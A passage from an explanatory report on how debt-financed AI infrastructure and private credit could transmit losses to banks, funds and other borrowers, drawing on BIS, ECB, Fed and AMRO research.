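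They offer two possible explanations for the equal spreads. BDCs may lend only to software firms that are as sound as their other borrowers, or competition among lenders may have loosened standards, leaving the risk underpriced. Their statistical comparison can't show which is right because it adjusts for the lender, the date and several loan terms, but not for how indebted each borrower is. A loan to a sound software firm and an underpriced loan to a risky one could therefore look the same.

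The low rate of missed payments is only mildly reassuring, because it takes time for a lost customer to lead to a missed payment. Some borrowers can also pay in kind, adding the interest to their debt instead of paying cash. Borrowers did this on 12.8% of BDC loans in the third quarter of 2025, according to the S&P research in Alternative Credit Investor. That share was about the same as a year earlier.

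Shareholders didn't seem to distinguish much between BDCs with more software lending and those with less. The bulletin compares 17 listed BDCs that had a lot of it with 17 that had little, and finds similar share prices relative to dividends. But it sorts them by their software lending in 2020, and a fund with few software loans then could have many by 2025. The data also stop at the end of 2025. The Star's *Private credit stress raises systemic fears* (2026) reports that by April 2026 some listed BDCs traded about 20% below the stated value of their assets, and that investors were asking for their money back at a faster rate, partly because they feared for software companies. Investors seem to have worried about the whole sector before they worked out which funds were most at risk.

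#### Could BDCs absorb the losses?

BDCs could probably survive a fairly bad outcome. Losing 10% of their software lending would cost them $11.5 billion, or about 2% of their assets. For a BDC that borrows as much as its shareholders have put in, a 2% loss on assets would cost shareholders about 4% of their money. The law limits how much BDCs can borrow, and most of the loans they make have collateral and are first in line for repayment.

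The losses would be uneven, however. The five largest lenders hold about 37% of the software loans, so they would bear more than $4 billion of that $11.5 billion. Funds also increasingly share borrowers. Companies with at least seven BDCs among their lenders now account for about 60% of software lending, up from less than 10% in 2015. A pension fund that spreads its money across several BDCs may therefore own pieces of the same loans.

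BDCs that aren't listed on a stock exchange hold about a quarter of the software loans, and their investors can leave only by asking the fund to buy back their shares. The funds typically cap buybacks at 5% of assets a quarter. Four quarters at the cap would remove almost a fifth of a fund's assets, and Avalos and colleagues cite research finding that cash and loan repayments usually don't cover repeated withdrawals of this size. Managers may also choose to exceed the cap to protect their reputation. In early 2026 a large fund exceeded its cap for the first time.

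The main worry in Bulletin 128 is about lenders other than BDCs, which account for less than a quarter of the roughly $500 billion lent to software firms. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren think other direct lenders have similar portfolios, because software makes up 19% of all direct lending and 21% of BDC lending. But similar shares of software lending give little indication of how much those other lenders have borrowed, or from whom.

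### How a bank can lend to AI without meaning to

Some of those lenders borrow from banks, so a bank can have money at risk in AI without lending to a data centre or owning an AI bond.

Suppose investors put $1 billion into a private credit fund, and a bank gives the fund a $600 million credit line. The fund draws $200 million and lends $1.2 billion to SPVs that build data centres. The bank records a $200 million loan to a financial company. The loan looks very safe because the data-centre loans would have to lose five-sixths of their value before the bank lost anything.

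Then news about AI turns bad, and investors withdraw $400 million. The fund can't sell its loans quickly, so it pays the investors by drawing the rest of its credit line. The bank's lending to the fund has now tripled to $600 million, although nobody at the bank decided to lend more to AI. The bank is also less protected, because it now loses money if the fund's loans lose more than half of their value.

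According to the BIS box, banks also support the SPVs directly with funding lines, which an SPV could draw on if another lender backed out. A bank that arranges a large loan and plans to sell it may have to keep it if buyers withdraw.

An exposure figure that counts only money already lent will be too low in a crisis, because it leaves out the unused part of credit lines, which banks often can't refuse to pay out. Banks report that part separately, as a commitment.

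Private credit has already led to losses and disputes at banks. Avalos and colleagues mention a dispute between banks over invoices that a borrower had pledged twice, and a global bank that took fraud-related charges in connection with a large private credit firm. They cite these cases as evidence of weak checks on borrowers, not as losses on AI.

Since the end of 2024, US regulators have required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to report their loans to non-bank financial companies in five groups, including loans to private equity funds and to firms that lend to businesses. This helps supervisors see which banks lend heavily to credit funds, but it doesn't show whether the funds lend to data centres, software firms or other kinds of business.

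### The ECB's findings for the euro area

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most recent official assessment of who in Europe is exposed. In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that banks are not exposed "in material terms" to a correction in AI-related assets, but could still suffer through their "strong links with non-banks". The review finds greater weaknesses in some parts of the non-bank sector. One of its boxes, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), covers AI debt, and another discusses what big technology companies' euro bonds mean for investors.

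Euro area investors' main direct link to the AI build-out is the bonds that companies issue in euros to pay for AI infrastructure. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports this exposure. Colliander's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (2026) adds that the ECB sees a risk for credit markets and funds if technology shares fall.

Twelve days before the review, Lagarde had written to two members of the European Parliament that the exposure of euro area entities to AI-related debt "remains low for now". She gave no figure. She added that AI-related bond sales were at an early stage and that the ECB expected them to grow substantially as more kinds of company borrowed. The low exposure in late 2026 is therefore a poor guide to exposure in 2028.

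The claim is easier to trust for bonds and bank loans than for private credit. Euro area central banks collect data on which sectors own which bonds and on individual bank loans to companies, so they can find a German insurer's Alphabet bonds quite easily. But if the same insurer owns part of a US credit fund that has lent to an SPV in Texas, the bond data show at most a stake in a fund.

In May, the ECB simulated a "severe shock" to global private credit markets and found that direct losses for euro area financial institutions would be "limited", according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB added that private credit could become a bigger source of losses if exposures grew rapidly and AI's cash flows fell short of expectations.

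FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* gives two of the ECB's reasons for this view. Private credit investors generally commit their money for longer, which makes a run less likely, and euro area banks are less exposed to this US market than they were to US subprime mortgages in 2007. Both reasons are sensible, though redemption requests at BDCs show that some private credit investors do expect to leave early.

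### What regulators cannot see

Private loans are hard to see partly because US securities law exempts many sales to large investors from full public disclosure, on the theory that these investors can ask their own questions. A regulator who doesn't supervise a private lender may not know that a loan exists, even though the lender may know the rent, exit clauses and collateral in detail.

Layers of companies make this worse. Suppose a pension fund invests $100 million in a credit fund. The credit fund borrows $50 million from a bank and lends the whole $150 million to an SPV, which builds a data centre for a technology company. Each party reports something true:

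| Who reports | What appears in its accounts | Does it mention AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | a $100 million stake in a credit fund | no |
| Bank | a $50 million loan to a financial company | no |
| Credit fund | a $150 million loan to an SPV | perhaps, if the SPV's business is clear |
| Technology company | a lease that hasn't started | in the notes, perhaps |

A regulator who looks only at the pension fund and the bank finds no AI debt, while adding up the first three rows gives $300 million, twice what the SPV owes. Finding the correct amount requires tracing the money through every layer, but different agencies usually supervise pension funds, banks and credit funds.

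Guarantees can also make exposure harder to see, because the company that owes the money may not be the one lenders rely on for repayment. An insurer could own $1 billion of Meta's bonds, $1 billion of Hyperion's debt and $1 billion of debt from another SPV with Meta as its tenant. It would appear to have three borrowers, but most of the $3 billion would depend on Meta. Insurers and their supervisors limit how much can go to one borrower, but a limit based only on the named borrower wouldn't catch this shared dependence on Meta.

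A listed guarantor has to disclose significant guarantees, but it may give one total for many deals and leave out what would trigger each payment. A private company may publish no accounts. The Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate, reported by EconoTimes, covers only what the hyperscalers might have to pay and doesn't identify the lenders relying on them.

Frost and colleagues and the ECB both warn that ownership ties between AI firms also make the financing harder to follow. Regulators often have to rely on values that fund managers calculate themselves. Private loans rarely trade, so a manager can keep valuing a loan at 98 cents on the dollar when no buyer would pay more than 85.

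#### What public data can and cannot answer

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note the Federal Reserve Board published on 17 July 2026, discusses publicly available data for assessing AI's impact. Public data such as company accounts, bond documents and construction statistics are best for measuring how much companies spend and what they owe in public markets. They can't show loan terms that a fund and an SPV keep private.

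A month later, in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026), a finance professor at the Wharton School, argued that the Fed should work as hard to understand private markets as it has to understand banks, housing and mortgages since 2008. Gomes wants the Fed to find out where the borrowing and short-term debt are concentrated and who would ultimately bear the losses, and to model how losses would spread. Gomes thinks raising interest rates would be a poor substitute because it could bring down weak borrowers the Fed doesn't know about.

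The Fed's autumn count of debt tied to advanced computing partly addresses this criticism. Policymakers can use it to see roughly how much borrowers owe in public markets, but not which lenders would fail if those borrowers did.

### More disclosure, and the objections

Authorities' calls for more transparency have mostly been general. In May the ECB stressed the need to make private credit less opaque and to reduce liquidity mismatches, in which investors can leave a fund sooner than its loans fall due. According to FStech, this resembled what the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had recommended earlier that month. The ECB's November review also calls for non-bank rules that take into account the whole financial system as well as the safety of each firm.

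Some agencies have started to gather the information. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research published a brief in 2026 on measuring the exposure of banks and others to private credit. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise in which banks and large private-market firms work out how they would react to a severe global downturn. This can reveal problems that no single firm would notice, such as ten funds all planning to draw on the same bank. But the firms take part voluntarily, and they may act differently in a crisis than they expect to.

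The most ambitious option would be to make other credit funds report loan by loan, as BDCs do. Fund managers can object that this would be expensive. If reporting cost $500,000 a year, it would be 0.05% of a $1 billion fund's assets but 0.5% of a $100 million fund's, so small funds might close or merge. Regulators could exempt funds below a certain size and still cover most of the lending, but managers might split large funds to stay under the threshold.

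Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Many borrowers choose private credit because they don't want competitors to know their plans. If a cloud company had to publish the rent and exit clauses for each data centre, its next landlord could use them to negotiate a higher rent. Some companies might respond by borrowing in countries with weaker rules.

Confidential reports to supervisors would avoid most of this. US managers of private funds already file such reports with the SEC, though these mostly cover each fund as a whole, not individual loans. A loan-level report wouldn't need to include the rent. A supervisor who knew the tenant, the guarantor and the most each had promised to pay could count how many lenders depended on Meta or Broadcom.

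The drawback of reporting only to regulators is that investors, who set the price of credit, wouldn't see the reports. Supporters of public disclosure can point to business development companies (BDCs), which have grown to $550 billion in assets while reporting every loan. But BDCs are also a reason not to expect too much from disclosure. Anyone can look up which software companies they lend to, yet in late 2025 those companies still paid about the same spreads as other borrowers.

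## How could trouble in AI lending reach other borrowers and markets?

AI borrowing can raise other borrowers' interest costs even if every AI company repays its loans. Savers have a limited amount to lend, so when Amazon or Meta sells billions of dollars of bonds, governments and other companies may have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. The best available estimate of this effect is small. Defaults could do far more damage, but the losses would have to pass through several layers of borrowers and lenders, many of which could absorb them.

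### Higher interest rates without a default

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond to maturity. Yields on US government bonds, known as Treasuries, affect nearly every borrower because lenders base mortgage and corporate loan rates on them. Investors measure small changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia of AMRO, an organisation in Singapore that monitors East Asian economies, examined how Treasury yields moved on days when the five hyperscalers announced new bonds. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that their sample covered 14 bond issues between January 2023 and October 2026. They left out two deals in which Microsoft only exchanged bonds and two announcements that coincided with major economic data.

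| Measure | Extra change on announcement days |
|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury yield | +3.8 basis points |
| Real yield | +3.1 basis points |
| Expected inflation | no significant difference |
| Term premium | +2.5 basis points |
| Expected short-term interest rates | no significant difference |

Economists can split a ten-year yield into a real yield and expected inflation, or into the average short-term rate that investors expect and a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money for that long. Most of the rise was in the real yield and the term premium, so Lu and Xia think it came mainly from the supply of long-term corporate debt and the amount of investment the AI boom seems to need. They found little sign that the announcements made investors expect more inflation or higher rates from the Federal Reserve.

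Long-term debt has this effect because long bonds are riskier to own. If market rates rise from 5% to 6%, a 5% bond with two years left loses about 2% of its price, while one with 16.5 years left loses about 10%. The dollar bonds that the hyperscalers sold in the first three quarters of 2026 had an average maturity of 16.5 years and totaled about $160 billion, a fifth of what the US Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities. The rising share of long-term debt that Eren describes therefore makes the hyperscalers compete with the US government for the same lenders.

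Insurers and pension funds, the natural buyers of long bonds, are turning to technology companies' debt, according to Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (2026). When an insurer buys a long Amazon bond instead of a Treasury, the government has to find another buyer. Baird-Remba reports that experts disagree about how much this affects interest rates.

An increase of 3.8 basis points would add only about $150 a year to the interest on a $400,000 mortgage, if the lender passed on all of it. But if all 14 increases had lasted, they would have added about half a percentage point to the ten-year yield, or more than $2,000 a year on the same mortgage. A comparison of single days can't show how much of the rise lasted.

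Fourteen is also a small sample. If the yield jumped 20 basis points on one of those days for an unrelated reason, the average would rise by 1.4 basis points. Companies also choose when to make their announcements, and they may prefer days when investors are optimistic. Investors might be selling Treasuries to buy shares on those days anyway, which would raise yields even if the new bonds had no effect.

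Lu and Xia mention a bias in the opposite direction. Investors often expect large deals, so yields may rise before a company announces one, and the estimate misses that earlier rise. But Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* that credit strategists complain that AI bond sales are "poorly telegraphed". If the strategists are right, more of the rise comes on the day of the announcement, and the estimate misses less of it.

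The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) links higher US interest rates to the roughly $500 billion that large technology companies have borrowed since 2024. AI borrowing probably explains only a modest part of the increase. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) attributes the spring 2026 rise in long-term yields to the war in Iran, which made investors expect interest rates to stay high and worry about government finances. Lu and Xia's method is useful here because it separates announcement days from months of other news.

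Real yields can also rise if AI makes the economy more productive. In the BIS report's simulations, higher productivity raises the natural rate of interest, roughly the real rate that keeps an economy in balance. Companies that benefit from AI could then afford to pay more. A family with a mortgage, or a government in Southeast Asia that borrows in dollars, would pay the higher rate whether or not it shared in the gains.

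### Do other companies pay a higher spread?

AI bonds could also raise other companies' borrowing costs by widening credit spreads, the extra yield that companies pay over government bonds. There was little sign of this up to May 2026. According to the BIS, corporate spreads narrowed in 2025 while AI-related firms sold record volumes of bonds. Spreads widened when the war in Iran began, then fell back to levels low by historical standards.

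Those figures don't rule out an effect, since spreads might have been even lower without the AI bonds. But if AI companies had been using up the available money, other borrowers should have gotten worse terms, and on average they didn't.

Spreads began to widen for some AI firms. The BIS tracked the average price of default insurance on 14 investment-grade AI firms, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Oracle and Alibaba, and compared it with an index of North American companies in the lowest investment-grade band. The change since January 2025 was small, roughly 20 basis points at most, but it means investors were charging AI borrowers for some of the extra risk.

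More investors were uneasy by the autumn. The strategists in Baird-Remba's October article expected several years of heavy AI issuance to strain investors' portfolios. PIMCO says very large deals have started to test investors' demand for long-dated AI debt. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company. A fund that can put at most 2% of its money into each hyperscaler's bonds can put at most 10% into all five combined, however good the terms are.

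The French bank BNP Paribas expects spreads on euro bonds to widen as hyperscalers sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. BNP is itself an AI lender, one of seven banks that lent $830 million to the French AI developer Mistral. S&P's projection for 2026 is also $400 billion, though it covers a few more companies. On that measure, sales would stay about as high in 2027, but investors would still have to buy another year's worth of bonds.

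US technology companies now sell bonds in the euro area too, as Vaz Cruz (2026) discusses in *Big tech, big debt* on the ECB's blog. A European manufacturer therefore has to compete with them for lenders at home.

Suppose investors have $100 billion to put into new bonds, while ordinary companies want to borrow $80 billion and hyperscalers want $40 billion. Some borrowers must offer a higher spread to attract more savings, or borrow less. The hyperscalers can afford to pay more, and they may believe that falling behind in AI would cost them more than slightly higher interest. A maker of car parts may have to postpone a new factory. If it borrows $1 billion anyway at a spread 0.3 percentage points higher, it pays an extra $3 million a year.

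The higher spread affects only new borrowing at first, because most bonds pay a fixed rate. If a seventh of a company's debt matures each year, its average borrowing cost rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year. Companies that borrow at floating rates, as many users of private credit do, pay more as soon as the benchmark rate rises, but their spread usually stays the same until they refinance.

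### A bond market with a few very large borrowers

The hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide rose from under 1% in 2024 to about 10% in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures reported in The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026).

The Bank of England's figures are slightly lower, at 8% and just over $305 billion, according to EconoTimes. If the Bank's two figures cover the same bonds, worldwide issuance is about $3.8 trillion, and the IMF's 10% would be about $380 billion, close to S&P's $400 billion projection. The IMF and the Bank seem to agree on the scale, and may differ mainly in when they counted or which bonds they included.

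The hyperscalers' weight in bond indices rises more slowly than their share of new bonds, but the increase would take years to reverse because index funds hold the bonds until they mature or leave the index.

PIMCO asks whether the five hyperscalers' growing weight in indices could have wider effects. One danger is that the five could get into trouble together, because they sell similar services and OpenAI and Anthropic are important customers for several of them. An index fund with 5% in five hyperscalers is less diversified than one with 5% in an airline, a brewer, a drug maker, a bank and a railway, even if all ten companies have the same credit rating.

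The Culled Criterion also links $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion of future cloud and chip revenue through circular deals, and warns of wrong-way risk, the risk that a lender's protection loses value just when the lender needs it. For example, a cloud company's contracts with AI developers may reassure its bondholders, but if those developers run out of money, the contracts and the company's stakes in the developers lose value together. Frost and colleagues likewise warn that circular investment creates risks for the wider economy.

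#### When a large borrower loses its rating

A downgrade can spread trouble even if the borrower never misses a payment. Many insurers and funds have to limit their holdings of bonds rated below investment grade, and funds that track an investment-grade index sell bonds that drop out of it. Oracle is the obvious case to watch because S&P rates it BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The Straits Times reports fears of contagion from Oracle, which has heavy debts and delayed projects.

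Suppose a company with $100 billion of bonds falls below investment grade, and its investors sell half of them. High-yield funds are the likely buyers, but $50 billion is a lot for a market of perhaps $1.5 trillion. To raise the money, these funds might sell the bonds of hotel chains and small oil companies. Spreads would then rise for those borrowers, even though they have nothing to do with AI and are no less able to repay their debts.

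Several things could limit the damage. Index providers usually combine the ratings of several agencies, so a downgrade by one agency may not be enough to remove a bond from an index. Investors also tend to see a downgrade coming and sell gradually, and insurers can often keep a downgraded bond if they hold more capital against it. The company could protect its rating by selling new shares or cutting capex, though cutting capex would hurt its suppliers.

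### What the BIS compares with 2008

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report* warns about how an AI bust might affect credit. It makes a more limited comparison than Constantin's headline, which says that such a bust could hit credit markets "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis".

Share prices and credit are linked because a fall in a company's value reduces the margin that protects its lenders. If a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million, its assets can lose 40% of their value before they no longer cover the debts. If the assets first fall to $80 million, they can lose only 25% of that value. A sharp fall in share prices can therefore lead investors to demand higher spreads from companies in many industries.

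The BIS compared monthly changes in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, with changes in US corporate spreads from January 1997 to May 2026. Spreads tended to rise when shares fell, especially for companies below investment grade. Shares and corporate debt rarely fell sharply together, but the BIS cites two precedents, the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020, when investors sold almost everything to raise cash at the start of the pandemic.

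The BIS says that a new repricing of risk "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" by setting off a corporate credit freeze. It names an AI bust and higher interest rates as possible triggers. The report does not estimate the probability of this outcome or the resulting losses.

The two precedents are also very different. In 2008, banks had made huge losses on mortgages, several failed, and the recession lasted a year and a half. In March 2020, the worst of the panic in credit markets lasted only weeks, because central banks lent freely and the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds. "Similarly disruptive" could therefore mean anything from a few weeks of market panic to a deep recession. The comparison supports the claim that credit could suddenly become scarce for ordinary companies, but not that an AI bust would destroy as much wealth or bring down as many banks as 2008 did.

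#### Why companies might build too much

The report also explains why the companies might build so much that a bust becomes likely. It says the hyperscalers may believe that only a few firms with the best technology will dominate the market. Suppose five firms compete for profits worth $1 trillion. If each spends $150 billion, together they spend $750 billion and make $250 billion. If each raises its spending to $250 billion to get ahead of the others, together they spend $1.25 trillion and lose $250 billion. A firm that held back alone might lose its whole share of the market, so none wants to be the first to stop.

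The BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul built a more detailed model of such a contest, with debt and investments between firms. In the model, the sector's total gain after capital spending and debt payments shrinks as firms commit more money between 2025 and 2030. The gain can turn into a loss in the bad scenario, where AI's productivity is 50% lower than hoped and some of the financing collapses.

The model helps explain how sensible companies could jointly overspend. It is weak evidence about how likely a bust is, because it assumes the 50% drop and includes only part of what AI might be worth to the wider economy.

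### From a disappointing investment to a credit freeze

If disappointment with AI could lead to a wider freeze in five steps, and each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. If each step had an 80% chance, it would be about 33%. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but we can identify what would make each step more or less likely.

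#### A borrower can't replace its loan

Suppose AI revenues disappoint and lenders become cautious. A company set up to own a data centre owes $8 billion on a loan that is due, and new lenders offer only $6 billion. It has to find the other $2 billion or default.

The long maturities of AI bonds are the best protection against this. If the roughly $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing fell due evenly over ten years, about $55 billion would mature during a six-month market closure. Many borrowers could repay from their earnings. The protection is weaker for chip loans, which tend to be shorter, and for borrowers whose loans fall due together.

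A closed market would do more immediate harm to companies that rely on new loans to keep building. The five hyperscalers' debt grew by nearly $160 billion in the twelve months to mid-2026. At that pace, a six-month closure would leave them about $80 billion short. Alphabet and Microsoft could keep building for a while with their own cash. But a neocloud with a half-finished site might be unable to pay its builders without new loans.

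#### Guarantors and builders cut spending

If a project fails, its lenders may be able to claim on a guarantee. A strong guarantor can cover the loss and keep it from spreading, at some cost to its own shareholders. Guarantors would be under more strain if several guarantees fell due at once. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at about $4 trillion, and they could not postpone many of the other payments included in that figure.

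A company that has to pay on guarantees and can't easily borrow will probably cut its capital spending. That protects its lenders but hurts its suppliers. The BIS is particularly worried about the contractors that design data centres, buy the equipment and manage the construction, because their finances are comparatively weak.

Suppose such a contractor has annual revenue of $10 billion, costs of $9.5 billion and interest payments of $200 million. Then hyperscalers cancel AI projects, and its revenue falls by 40%, to $6 billion. It lays off workers and cuts its costs by 35%, to $6.175 billion. It now loses $175 million a year before paying interest. Its lenders could lose money because of the cancelled projects, although they never financed a data centre.

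Contractors with other customers are safer. Electricity companies need new power lines whether or not AI is profitable, and other projects may be waiting because skilled workers and equipment are in short supply. Cancellation fees would also limit contractors' losses. The most exposed suppliers are those that borrowed to build factories or hire staff for data-centre work and can't easily switch to other work.

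#### Credit funds sell what they can

Bad news may also lead investors to withdraw money from credit funds. The BIS reports that some direct lending funds for ordinary savers have already sold assets to return money to investors, even though their contracts didn't require it.

Suppose a fund has lent $100 million to AI companies and $900 million to dental clinics, software makers and food distributors. Its investors want $100 million back. Nobody will pay a fair price for the AI loans, so the fund sells $100 million of its other loans. If it has to accept 95 cents on the dollar, other funds may have to lower the values they report for similar loans, which could frighten those funds' investors too. The clinics will find it harder to get their next loan, even though they did nothing wrong.

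The remaining investors are worse off too, because AI loans now make up more than 11% of the fund instead of 10%. This gives them a reason to leave before others do.

Limits on withdrawals can stop such a run by giving the fund time to collect repayments instead of selling loans. But the fund still makes fewer new loans, because it has to save cash for departing investors. Avalos and colleagues think that low borrowing and good collateral may limit the damage from business development companies, although narrower spreads leave these funds with less income to absorb losses.

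The BIS wants regulators to require more careful cash management from open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw their money on request. It also favours minimum haircuts on loans against securities. A haircut is the gap between what the collateral is worth and what the lender will lend against it. With a 10% haircut, a fund can borrow at most $90 against a $100 bond, so the lender has some protection if it has to sell the bond quickly.

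#### Banks run short of room

A fund can also raise cash by drawing on its credit line at a bank. This helps the fund avoid a fire sale but spreads the problem to the bank. Suppose the bank needs $10 of capital for every $100 of loans. If funds suddenly draw $20 billion, the bank needs $2 billion of capital to support those loans, minus whatever it had already set aside for the unused credit lines. It might then turn down other customers to conserve capital.

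Banks with plenty of spare capital can keep lending, and central banks can supply cash against good collateral. The BIS calls the gains in bank resilience over the past decade encouraging but warns they won't last by themselves. It urges countries to finish introducing Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis, and to resist broad deregulation.

The BIS adds that banks are tied to private credit through insurers. A bank might lend to a credit fund and separately do business with an insurer that owns part of the same fund. The bank might not realize that the two customers are connected until both need cash at the same time.

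#### Ordinary companies stop investing

The freeze reaches the wider economy if companies with no connection to AI can't borrow at a price they can afford. Small and mid-sized companies would suffer most, because they rely on banks and private credit and can't easily sell bonds to the public. These companies also provide a large share of new jobs.

According to the BIS, direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, and it now makes up about 15% of their portfolios. If investors withdrew from the funds altogether, the damage could spread to the borrowers who make up the other 85%. But the funds might survive, since most of their borrowers would still have the same customers and income as before.

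Falling investment would hurt the economy even if lenders kept lending. The BIS cites some estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, so if the hyperscalers' capex stayed at $690 billion for another year, it would add nothing. If it fell to $500 billion, the drop would equal about 0.6% of a $32 trillion US economy.

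Other countries would bear part of that, because much of the money goes to imported equipment. Asian economies supply around 60% of US imports of AI-related products, so a spending cut in Texas could mean fewer orders for factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia. Lower US demand would reduce the income of companies that owe money to Asian banks, even if those banks had lent nothing to an American data centre.

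Trouble could also spread through share prices. US shares make up about 64% of a widely used global share index, so a fall led by AI companies would affect savers in many countries. If US households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year. Shops, restaurants and airlines would then find it harder to pay their debts.

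### Could central banks and governments stop it?

Central banks can interrupt this process at several points. They can cut interest rates to make refinancing cheaper, lend to banks whose borrowers draw heavily on their credit lines, and buy bonds when private buyers withdraw. In March 2020 the Fed's promise to buy corporate bonds brought spreads down before it had bought any. Governments can also support demand by spending more or cutting taxes.

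The BIS thinks such rescues have become harder because the war in Iran raised energy prices and inflation, and because many governments already had high debts and large deficits. A central bank that cuts rates while inflation is high may make inflation worse, and a government that borrows more may push up long-term interest rates.

The danger depends on what sets off the trouble. If AI investment collapsed while inflation was under control, demand would fall and the Fed could cut rates quickly. If the Fed had caused the collapse by raising rates to fight inflation, it would have to choose between rescuing borrowers and keeping prices stable. The second case is more dangerous for AI lenders because their borrowers would face weak demand and expensive refinancing at the same time.

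## What long-term risks does the Kansas City Fed see beyond overpriced shares?

Sharma and George, two economists at the Kansas City Fed, think the AI build-out may change the financial system in ways that outlast any fall in share prices. The abstract of their paper *Beyond Valuations*, published on 5 October 2026, calls these changes structural shifts but does not specify them. Other research suggests what they might be. There is good evidence that AI is changing the kinds of debt companies owe, though perhaps not permanently. AI has probably made the US economy only slightly more volatile, and it has expanded only a small part of US manufacturing. Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, has separately asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail.

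### Why the distinction matters

A fall in share prices can do more damage when the shares' owners have borrowed against them. Suppose households own $100 billion of AI shares and have no debts. If the shares lose 30% of their value, the households are $30 billion poorer, but nobody defaults. If investment funds own the shares instead and have borrowed $80 billion against them, the same fall leaves the shares worth $70 billion. The lenders could lose $10 billion, and they may cut their lending to everyone else.

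The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Bank staff expected the consequences of a fall in AI-related asset prices to grow, because companies would fund much of the coming investment with debt. A shift to debt can therefore make the financial system more fragile well before prices fall.

One test of whether a change is structural is whether it would remain if AI shares lost half their value and did not recover. Investors' exuberance would disappear within weeks, but a 20-year lease would still bind the tenant, and a pension fund would still own its 30-year bonds. Some lasting changes could improve stability, such as the shift of long-term loans to patient investors that Slok welcomes.

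### Has corporate borrowing changed for good?

The mix of corporate debt has changed. According to 樊, the Fed's November report describes debt for advanced computing as a blend of public bonds, private loans, structured credit (pooled loans divided into layers with different risks) and project finance (loans repaid from the income of a single project). Slok also calls the financing "structurally different" from that of earlier technology booms.

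But the Fed found that total business debt was still falling slowly relative to the size of the economy, though it remained in the top quarter of its historical range. So far, AI borrowing seems to have changed which income lenders depend on, without causing a surge in total debt. If an airline repays $10 billion and a neocloud borrows $10 billion, total debt stays the same, but lenders now depend on chip rents instead of ticket sales.

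The change could last a long time. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, published by the Dallas Fed, expect AI's financing needs to be "large and persistent". They say investors in long-term debt should watch three things:

- Technology companies are selling more long-term bonds.
- Borrowers may use swaps to exchange the floating interest on private loans for fixed payments. Somebody else then receives fixed payments for years, which carries much the same interest-rate risk as owning a long bond.
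- AI borrowers may crowd banks and other financial companies out of the bond market.

If they are right about persistence, the upward pressure on long-term interest rates could last for years.

The hyperscalers could still reverse much of this by cutting their capex to well below their operating cash flow, which would let them stop borrowing and repay bonds as they matured. A change in the lenders would be harder to reverse, because a fund that has hired staff to assess data centres and promised its investors the returns will look for other data centres to finance when the hyperscalers stop borrowing.

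### Does AI make the economy more volatile?

A more volatile economy would be bad for lenders even if average growth stayed the same, because borrowers would have more years in which they couldn't pay. In the Kansas City Fed working paper *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, Muñoz Henao and Sly (2026) estimate that growth in the industries that produce AI raised the volatility of US output by 2.8% between 2019 and 2024.

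#### The method

Their model, which they adapted from the economists Vasco Carvalho and Xavier Gabaix, starts from the fact that productivity is steadier in some industries than in others. If activity moves from a steady industry to an erratic one, the whole economy becomes more erratic. For each industry, Muñoz Henao and Sly take its sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), *s*, and the standard deviation of its productivity growth, *σ*. They combine these into a figure for the whole economy:

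volatility = (1 + *ψ*) / *α* × √(sum of (*s* × *σ*)² over all industries)

Here *ψ* measures how strongly people's work responds to changes in pay, and *α* is the share of national income that goes to workers. The model uses an industry's total sales, including sales to other businesses, because trouble at a supplier also affects its customers.

Muñoz Henao and Sly count two sectors as producers of AI:

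| Sector | Standard deviation of productivity growth | Sales relative to GDP, 2024 | Share of the squared total, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 11.2 | 2.96% | 12.2% |
| Miscellaneous professional and technical services | 2.1 | 7.55% | 2.8% |
| Median sector | 3.4 | 1.46% | 0.3% |

Data processing accounts for nearly all of the reported 2.8% rise in volatility. It is more than three times as volatile as the median sector, and its sales rose by 0.77% of GDP between 2019 and 2024, which is consistent with the 2.8% figure. The paper's introduction mentions a larger rise, from 1.5% to 3%, but that would have raised volatility by almost 5%.

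The other sector is less volatile than the median, so the bank's web summary of *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?* slightly overstates the case when it places the boom in "the most volatile sectors" of the economy.

#### How large is the effect?

A 2.8% increase in volatility is small. If economic growth typically strays from its trend by 2 percentage points, it would now stray by 2.06. The increase is 3.5 times the effect of the information technology boom of the late 1990s, but that effect was only 0.8%. Muñoz Henao and Sly call the consequences "relatively modest" by historical standards. The growth of oil and gas in the late 1970s raised volatility about four times as much.

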